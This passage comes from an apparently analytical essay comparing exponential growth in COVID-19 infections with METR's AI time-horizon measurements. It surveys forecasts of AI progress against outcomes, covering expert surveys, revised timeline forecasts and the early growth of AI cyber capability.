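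Hoping that milder measures would work was more reasonable in September than in late October. Germany and Britain had both kept infections low over the summer without a lockdown, and growth was slow enough that local rules seemed worth trying. But by the time a government knows that a mild measure has failed, contact tracers may already be overwhelmed. Even New Zealand's tracers were close to capacity in some areas when the country had 70 to 80 cases a day. Mild measures are therefore most likely to work while case numbers are low, which is also when it is hardest to win political support for them.

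Remembering the spring probably made leaders more inclined to delay as well as more cautious. Keren's inflation experiments suggested that people who have lived with fast growth underestimate it less, but by autumn German and British leaders had also seen the harm a lockdown could do, which Ardern had not when she imposed her first. An exaggerated forecast could also lead leaders to doubt the next one. On 14 December, with the more contagious Alpha variant spreading in London, Vallance noted that Johnson was saying the graphs had been "wrong" last time and had not stood up to press scrutiny. Michael Gove, a senior minister, replied that the government had been "too lenient & too late" before and should not repeat the mistake.

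Scotland is the best comparison for England that autumn, because it had a similar spring and relied on the same UK government for much of its economic support. According to the Inquiry, the Scottish government quickly introduced strict local measures, cases grew more gradually, and the country avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. But like the other three governments, it failed to act on the Alpha variant until infections had reached a critical level.

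## The METR time-horizon graph and the comparison with February 2020

In September 2025 and February 2026, two widely read essays argued that most people were repeating the mistake of early 2020 with AI. Both relied on a graph from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The graph shows the length of tasks the best models can complete, which has doubled at a fairly steady pace for years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's "first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

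### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times.
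2. The AI model attempts each task six times, and a program checks whether it succeeded.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, P is 50%. A success rate of 80% requires β(ln h − ln t) to equal ln 4. If β is 1, this happens at a quarter of h, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a 30-minute horizon at 80%.

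A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success overall on tasks that take people two hours, but its chance varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model works, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer.

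METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR projected that if the trend carried over to real software work, AI could automate many month-long tasks within five years. A working month is about 167 hours, or 200 times 50 minutes. Growing 200-fold takes 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months each.

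### Faster growth, weaker measurements

The horizon soon grew faster than that. The table projects later models' horizons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, using two doubling times.

| Model | Released | Predicted, doubling every 7 months | Predicted, doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 25 min | 2 h 10 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h | 4 h | 4 h 53 min |
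| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 h 35 min | 6 h | about 12 h |

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 3.6 months), compared with threefold a year before 2024 (7.6 months). A forecast that correctly compounded METR's March 2025 rate would have been too low by a factor of more than four within a year. Merkel made the same error in September 2020, when she applied the summer's growth rate to the autumn.

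The estimates became less precise as the models improved. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was still too few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. Even 5.3 hours would imply a doubling time of a little over four months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

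METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remained exponential on tasks where a program can check the answer, but that models were weaker on other tasks. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But those designs had improved, with METR rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

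In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the results depend on the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so in this respect the error resembles a constant reporting lag in an epidemic. But if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the error would not be constant and the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

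Models also do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's graph. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes).

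These ratios depend heavily on the 80% threshold. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees give a model are impossible or too vague to complete, it cannot reach 80% at any task length, however capable it is. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted, and such tasks could help explain why. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check. People disagree about how to interpret the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

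### Two essays about February 2020

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* in September 2025. He wrote that in early 2020 anyone could have foreseen the pandemic by extrapolating the trend, but politicians and journalists kept treating it as "a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon". He wrote that people now noticed AI made programming mistakes and concluded that it would never program as well as a person, or saw little difference between two successive models and decided that progress had stopped.

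Simple arithmetic explains the second observation. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the horizons of two models released two months apart differ by only 22%, which few people would notice in conversation. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 11. Schrittwieser used METR's graph to predict that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's measure in February, although a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unsupervised.

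However, the essay's history is too simple. British advisers did extrapolate the exponential in March 2020, but they used a doubling time that was too long. American modellers who forecast too few cases may have underestimated how many tests would be done. Extrapolating accurately required a good estimate of the growth rate, which was hard to get.

Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, made the comparison to a much larger audience in *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay from February 2026. Shumer asked readers to remember the weeks when a few people were talking about a virus overseas while restaurants were full and the stock market was doing well. Shumer thought the world was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. The essay's main evidence was that AI had taken over the technical part of Shumer's job, and Shumer predicted that other professions would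 follow. Shumer also cited METR's graph, on which the time horizon had reached nearly five hours and was doubling every seven months, perhaps every four.

Shumer also argued that most people judged AI by the free versions, which were more than a year behind the paid ones. A one-year lag would leave free users with about a third of the current time horizon if it doubles every seven months, or an eighth if it doubles every four months. Like a reporting lag in COVID-19 case counts, this delay can lead people to underestimate current models even if they understand exponential growth.

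Both men worked for companies that gain when people take AI seriously, which is a reason to check their evidence but not to dismiss it. Neither essay tests why people were unimpressed. Someone who says AI still makes mistakes may be judging it by its present level, as people judged the virus by its case count. Or they may accept the graph but doubt that success on well-defined programming tasks carries over to their own work. The figures from OpenAI and Epoch AI suggest this doubt was partly justified.

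### Markets instead of contagion

John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology show TBPN, disputed the comparison, as did Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, two lawyers who work on AI policy. They argued that AI spreads through markets and institutions, not by contagion. A virus spreads without anyone deciding to accept it, but a hospital that wants to use an AI model has to buy it, test it, change its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and it can stop at any step.

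Infected people cause new infections, so a country with twice as many infections will produce about twice as many new ones. METR's time horizon can double without any more hospitals adopting AI, so it doesn't directly measure how quickly AI changes people's lives. Adoption may also speed up as it spreads, because companies copy their competitors, but managers, regulators and customers can refuse or delay it, which nobody could do with the virus in March 2020. Readers who took Shumer's essay to mean that their jobs would change as suddenly as their lives did that month were confusing growth in AI's abilities with growth in its use.

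The objection applies less to METR's graph, which measures what models can do rather than how many people use them. Some consequences of better models also require very few users. A criminal group, for example, could use a model for hacking even if hospitals were slow to buy it. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect many of the economic effects to arrive gradually, but it gives no reason to expect the models to stop improving.

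### A curve that had already turned

Every epidemic slows eventually, and so must AI progress. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data already showed a slowdown. They took the 15 models that had set the pace since 2019 and fitted an S-curve,

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling. An S-curve grows fastest at its turning point, where it has reached half its ceiling. Their best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

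GPT-5 came out two months after that date, in August 2025, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The fitted curve typically misses the data by only about five minutes, so it must have been close to that value then. The curve was already above half its ceiling, so the ceiling can't be much higher than four and a half hours.

The preprint, dated 9 February 2026, did not include Claude Opus 4.5 among its 15 models, though METR had measured that model's time horizon at about five hours in December 2025. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Even the bottom of that estimate's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the implied ceiling.

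Ge and colleagues' fitting method made an early ceiling more likely. It minimised the error in minutes, so a 20% miss counted as 24 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon and 12 seconds for a model with a one-minute horizon. A handful of recent models therefore largely determined the curve. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling the same weight. The S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 compared with 340), partly because it was fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable.

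They also suggested that growth could look exponential if a model's ability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, and the second takes off as the first flattens. The product can look exponential as long as new technologies keep taking over. They estimated that the turning point was November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. If so, growth should have begun to slow in the second half of 2026. METR's November update still found exponential growth on tasks with checkable answers, but a few months is little time to detect a slowdown, especially in the range where measurements are least precise.

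Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. They were right on the narrower point about fragility, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling, γ. Far below the ceiling, the formula is close to a plain exponential, γe^(δ₁d + δ₂). If γ is ten times higher and the turning point comes later by the time it takes to grow tenfold, the early curve is almost the same. With a four-month doubling time, that delay is 13 months. METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own data, saying that tiny differences between early measurements lead to very different ceilings.

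### How long a trend might last

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argued from the failed fit that all exponential growth ends, but not necessarily when someone is analysing it. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of solar power, but both trends continued. Alexander chose these two examples because the forecasters were wrong. The Imperial model adapted to Sweden in 2020 was wrong in the opposite direction because it included too little slowing, and aircraft speed records, another of Alexander's examples, did level off, at about 3,500 km/h.

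The best way to predict the end of a trend, Alexander argues, is to understand what drives it. Someone who can't do that should fall back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so after seven years the typical expectation would be seven more. Under the simplest version of the rule, the chance that a trend of age T ends within the next s years is

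s / (T + s)

For an end within two years this gives 2/9, or 22%, which is Alexander's figure.

Lindy's law gives only weak assurance that a trend will continue, as the American epidemic shows. By 20 March 2020, cases had grown at least 4.7-fold every week for three weeks, and nearly ninefold in the latest. The law would have put the chance of a slowdown within another week at one in four, and the weekly factor then fell to five. A forecaster who knew that cities were closing had a much better reason to expect a change than the age of the trend. Lindy's law is a fair answer to someone who expects AI to stop improving now merely because it must stop one day, but it is poor evidence against anyone who can name a specific limit.

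*METR Time Horizons* suggests such a limit. Part of the recent speed-up came from moving computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Reinforcement learning's share of spending can't grow indefinitely, so the analysis predicted that the doubling time would lengthen again in 2026 or 2027, not that growth would stop. Later measurements could prove this prediction wrong.

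### No natural unit of ability

A different objection would remain even if the trend continued for another decade. In *General capability*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that AI ability has no unit in which one step always means the same amount of improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 50 tests, has risen in a nearly straight line, while METR's horizon has curved steeply upwards over the same years. Lewis thinks they show essentially the same progress on different scales.

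Lewis finds that, in METR's own results, each extra 6 percentage points in a model's overall score on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon. If scores rose by 6 points every four months, then over a year the score would rise by 18 points and the horizon would grow about eightfold. The score would be growing linearly and the horizon exponentially, although both summarise the same attempts at the same tasks.

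Lewis attributes the difference to human completion times, which rise roughly exponentially as a task gets harder for the person doing it. A mathematics student may need weeks for an exam question that a stronger student finishes in an hour, without being hundreds of times worse at mathematics. A task also has no single true length. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from METR's code.

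Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the horizon from 293 to 719 minutes. If the horizon measured ability in equal units, that increase of 426 minutes would be a bigger advance than everything AI had achieved up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds it absurd that a routine upgrade could be so large an advance. Nobody would object to a similar statement about an epidemic, because cases are people who can be counted.

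The intuition may be wrong, because employers pay for labour by the hour, and Lewis grants that tasks twice as long could be worth about twice as much. But OpenAI's figures show that METR's hours correspond only loosely to hours of useful work, so economic value doesn't justify the unit either.

Statistical evidence also suggests that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis similarly suspects that part of the apparent speed-up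 in 2024 came from models moving from one set of tasks in METR's collection to another. Neither point explains the growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon had already passed 30 minutes, where the range of similarly difficult tasks ended.

Lewis's objection undermines statements such as "AI is now twice as capable" and any argument that progress must be dangerous because the curve is steep. It doesn't change the ranking of the models, since Opus 4.6 completed tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not, whatever the scale. An official who wants to predict when a model will be able to do a particular kind of work can use a trend in either unit, provided the test resembles that work.

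### What an epidemic forecaster knows

Epidemic forecasters work with a quantity that can be counted. Testing missed most infections in March 2020, but better testing could have brought the count closer to the true number of infected people. Better tests of AI models can't approach a true amount of ability in the same way, because nobody has defined a unit of ability to count.

An epidemic forecaster also knows why cases multiply, and can estimate how much reducing contacts will lower the growth rate. AI forecasters know some of what drives their trend, such as the cost of data centres, but they can't derive a doubling time from it. The closest equivalent to transmission would be AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 found that AI might be speeding up this development at Anthropic by a factor of about two.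 If the effect strengthens, growth could become faster than exponential, whereas immunity slows an epidemic.

The third advantage is that the size of the population limits infections, and the forecaster can estimate how many people must become immune before cases fall. METR's scale may have no upper limit. METR (2026) sees a good argument that an AI able to do everything a person can would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon would eventually have to grow faster than exponentially. But there is little data on how much faster, and some forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on what they assume about this.

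These advantages were smaller in February 2020 than they look now. Governments had poor case counts, published estimates of the doubling time ranged from three days to a week, and changes in behaviour stopped the first wave long before the virus ran out of people to infect. Ministers had to decide with incomplete data and an uncertain growth rate, as officials reading METR's graph do now.

The part of the comparison that holds up is mostly advice about evidence. A model's failure at a task today is weak evidence of what its successors will do in two years, just as 100 cases were weak evidence of how many there would be a month later. Impressions of models go out of date, and so do published measurements, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and doesn't test them all. The growth rate also has to be re-estimated from recent data, since METR's estimated doubling time of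 seven months was too long within a year.

Estimates of how many deaths a week of delay caused in 2020 do not transfer to AI. They depend on the assumption that twice as many infections meant about twice as many deaths, and nobody has shown that a doubled time horizon means twice the harm or twice the benefit. AI's growth is also slower. One week multiplies infections by five at a three-day doubling time, but adds only 4% to the time horizon at a four-month doubling time, so the trend alone would rarely make an emergency decision within days necessary. The trend matters more for slow procedures such as legislation. A law that takes two years to pass would come into force after the horizon had grown 11-fold at METR's original rate, or 64-fold at the faster one, and legislators would have drafted it with much weaker models in mind.

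## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that AI's capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, so safety measures come too late. We can check this against written forecasts. Where forecasters gave their reasons, we can also ask whether exponential growth bias misled them.

In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised an early contest to forecast AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Within a year, the best model's score in competition mathematics was far above the forecast. The journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author concluded that the language models of 2022 and 2023 surprised machine-learning researchers, most other people and even superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events. But experts have not always underestimated AI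 progress. About six years before ChatGPT, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges their answers "just right" overall.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate exponential growth, which we would not expect if exponential growth bias were the main problem. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored forecasts that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications.

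The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows the same contrast. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. But superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and climate experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend.

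### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year's AI progress for the website AI Digest, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Nearly three-quarters of the forecasters had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This group should have been better prepared for rapid progress than almost anyone else.

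| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
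| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly because the errors of early and late forecasters offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), about a third of the forecasters answered before the announcement. Their median was roughly 30% below the eventual score, while the median of those who answered later was about 10% too high. The early group had used a figure that went out of date within weeks, much as ministers in 2020 used old case counts.

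Some forecasters said the Cybench tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. They may have judged the models' abilities accurately and been wrong only about what companies would publish.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Better arithmetic would not have corrected the mistake about weapons. Many forecasters had argued that a model could hardly invent a new kind of threat, but OpenAI's definition also covered a model that gave enough help to someone with basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that condition.

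### Scores that stop at 100%

Missing a benchmark score is poor evidence of straight-line thinking because a score can't keep growing exponentially. Cybench scores multiplied by 2.3 in 2025, and another year at that rate would take them to 192%. A score that follows an S-curve does have something that grows exponentially, the ratio of problems solved to problems unsolved. For a score p, this ratio is

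p / (1 − p)

On Cybench, the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed rose from 35/65, or 0.54, to 82/18, or 4.6, an 8.5-fold increase. The median forecast of 62% implied a threefold increase. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast also implied roughly a threefold increase from o3's score of 71.7%, but the ratio rose only 1.7-fold. Forecasters therefore underestimated progress on Cybench and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a pattern that exponential growth bias would not produce. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above the highest possible average, 1.82, apparently forgetting that there was a ceiling.

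One forecaster does describe a mistake close to exponential growth neglect. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own predictions and those of others. He had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd writes that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Someone who treats the rise as two points instead of a doubling is adding when they should multiply. Thinking in doublings works only for low scores, because a score of 60% cannot double.

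Todd gives another reason for the same errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so that rate was too low, though it was a reasonable guess at the time.

### Revenue and the wrong rate

Revenue is a fairer test because it has no ceiling at 100%. The survey used annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion. Many of those who explained their reasoning multiplied this figure by two or three for a year's growth. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting figure.

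That starting figure was too low, because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The forecast was therefore wrong in two ways:

1. The outcome was 30.4/16, or 1.9 times the forecast.
2. The true starting figure was 6.4/4.7, or 1.36 times the one supplied.
3. Revenue grew 4.75-fold instead of 3.4-fold, a further factor of 1.40.
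4. Together, 1.36 × 1.40 gives the whole error of 1.9.

Old data and a low growth rate contributed almost equally to the error. Epoch AI puts more weight on the growth rate, since even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Either way, bad arithmetic can explain little of the error.

But the forecasters may still have had exponential growth bias. Surveys about the coming year are a weak test of it, because a one-year forecast takes a single multiplication, which most of Levy and Tasoff's subjects could do.

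Even people who study growth professionally can miscalculate it over a single period. Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast $17 billion for 2025, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that the companies' annualised revenue would reach $110 billion by December. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but from $30.5 billion it is a 3.6-fold increase; fivefold growth would give about $150 billion. This may be a slip of the pen, and the forecast's range was $60 billion to $300 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

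Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue did, so the revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

Their largest proportional error was in the other direction, because they overestimated how quickly public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem to grow about fivefold, but it rose by about half.

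AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Most of its questions concern values at the end of the year, so the forecasts can't be fully compared with outcomes until then.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The AI Digest forecasters were mostly enthusiasts who found the survey through social media or a newsletter. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a broader group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Several of the panel's forecasts have already proved too low.

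In a forecasting round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Luck can greatly affect a score on so few problems, but Todd gives an even higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

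The panel also underestimated progress in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had been more cautious, with a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

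No series of numbers led up to that date, so nobody could have predicted it by compounding a known rate. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He explains that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. He was wrong about the kind of ability a solution required.

METR's time horizon is more useful for detecting the bias because it has grown exponentially and has no ceiling at 100%. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast what the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time would be at the end of 2026, and the year in which it would reach eight hours. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians in the second and third columns below. The last two columns extend each group's forecast for 2026,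 one by adding the same number of hours each month and the other by keeping the same growth rate.

| Group | End of 2026 | Eight hours reached | If growth were a straight line | If growth were exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 2029 | 2027 |

Superforecasters predicted the same year that linear growth would give. Experts and the public expected even slower growth. These forecasts look more like exponential growth bias than any others discussed here.

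The two medians do not prove that panellists neglected exponential growth. Panellists may have expected progress to follow an S-curve and slow down, which would not require any error in compounding. The medians also come from separate questions, and the median forecaster may not have been the same person on both. The panellists' short-term forecasts may also prove too cautious. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and not far below the other two forecasts, with more than seven months left.

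None of these surveys tests exponential growth bias directly, because nobody told the participants what growth to assume. Jones made the same objection to the number-series experiments of the 1970s. A proper test would be to tell people that the horizon is 1.5 hours and will keep doubling every seven months, then ask how long it will be after 35 months. The correct answer is 48 hours, but someone who adds 1.5 hours every seven months will say nine. Giving another group the same numbers without mentioning AI would show whether views about AI affected the first group's answers.

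### Forecasts revised in 2026

Some forecasters who explicitly model compounding growth were surprised too. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been slower than forecast, at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

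The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then revised the group's forecasts in the other direction. It shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, which alone doubles or triples the projected horizon after two years. Partly for this reason, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

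Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their expected dates hadn't changed much. Less than three months later the dates changed a great deal, mainly because of METR's November study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that study in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's help alone had sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

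People who had built feedback and compounding into a model were thinking exponentially, but they had set the model's growth rate too low or left out something that raised it. Their new dates also depend on an uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical pace.

Cotra's forecasts show the same kind of error over a shorter period. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate to allow for a possible speed-up. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. In August, Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) checked ten other predictions and found that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected,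 with mathematics furthest ahead. But AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra had given about a 20% chance of happening by the end of the year.

Over about three months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect faster AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. METR's report and the speed of progress in mathematics influenced him. He argues that AI research consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable results, the kind of work AI already does best in mathematics. He came to believe that AI would speed up its own development, which would change the growth rate that a simple extrapolation holds constant.

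The revised forecasts have not yet been tested against outcomes, and they could overestimate how fast AI will progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He also complains that many of the revisions came late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were working. If he is right, some forecasters had the evidence for months and waited for an outside body to confirm it. However, the AI company leaders who published that evidence had an interest in being believed, and according to Todd, they had been slightly too optimistic before.

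Other researchers still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both consider the difference between their probabilities fairly small and agree that a serious plan is needed even at about 20%.

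## AI-enabled cyberattacks and the speed of response

A correct forecast of AI progress helps only if someone acts on it in time. Cyberattacks are a good test of whether people do, because evaluators have measured how fast AI's hacking ability is growing, and because in October 2026 two flaws in the software behind most of the world's websites forced governments and companies to respond within hours.

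### How fast hacking ability grows

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cybersecurity tasks. Like METR, it measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task would take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then did better than projected.

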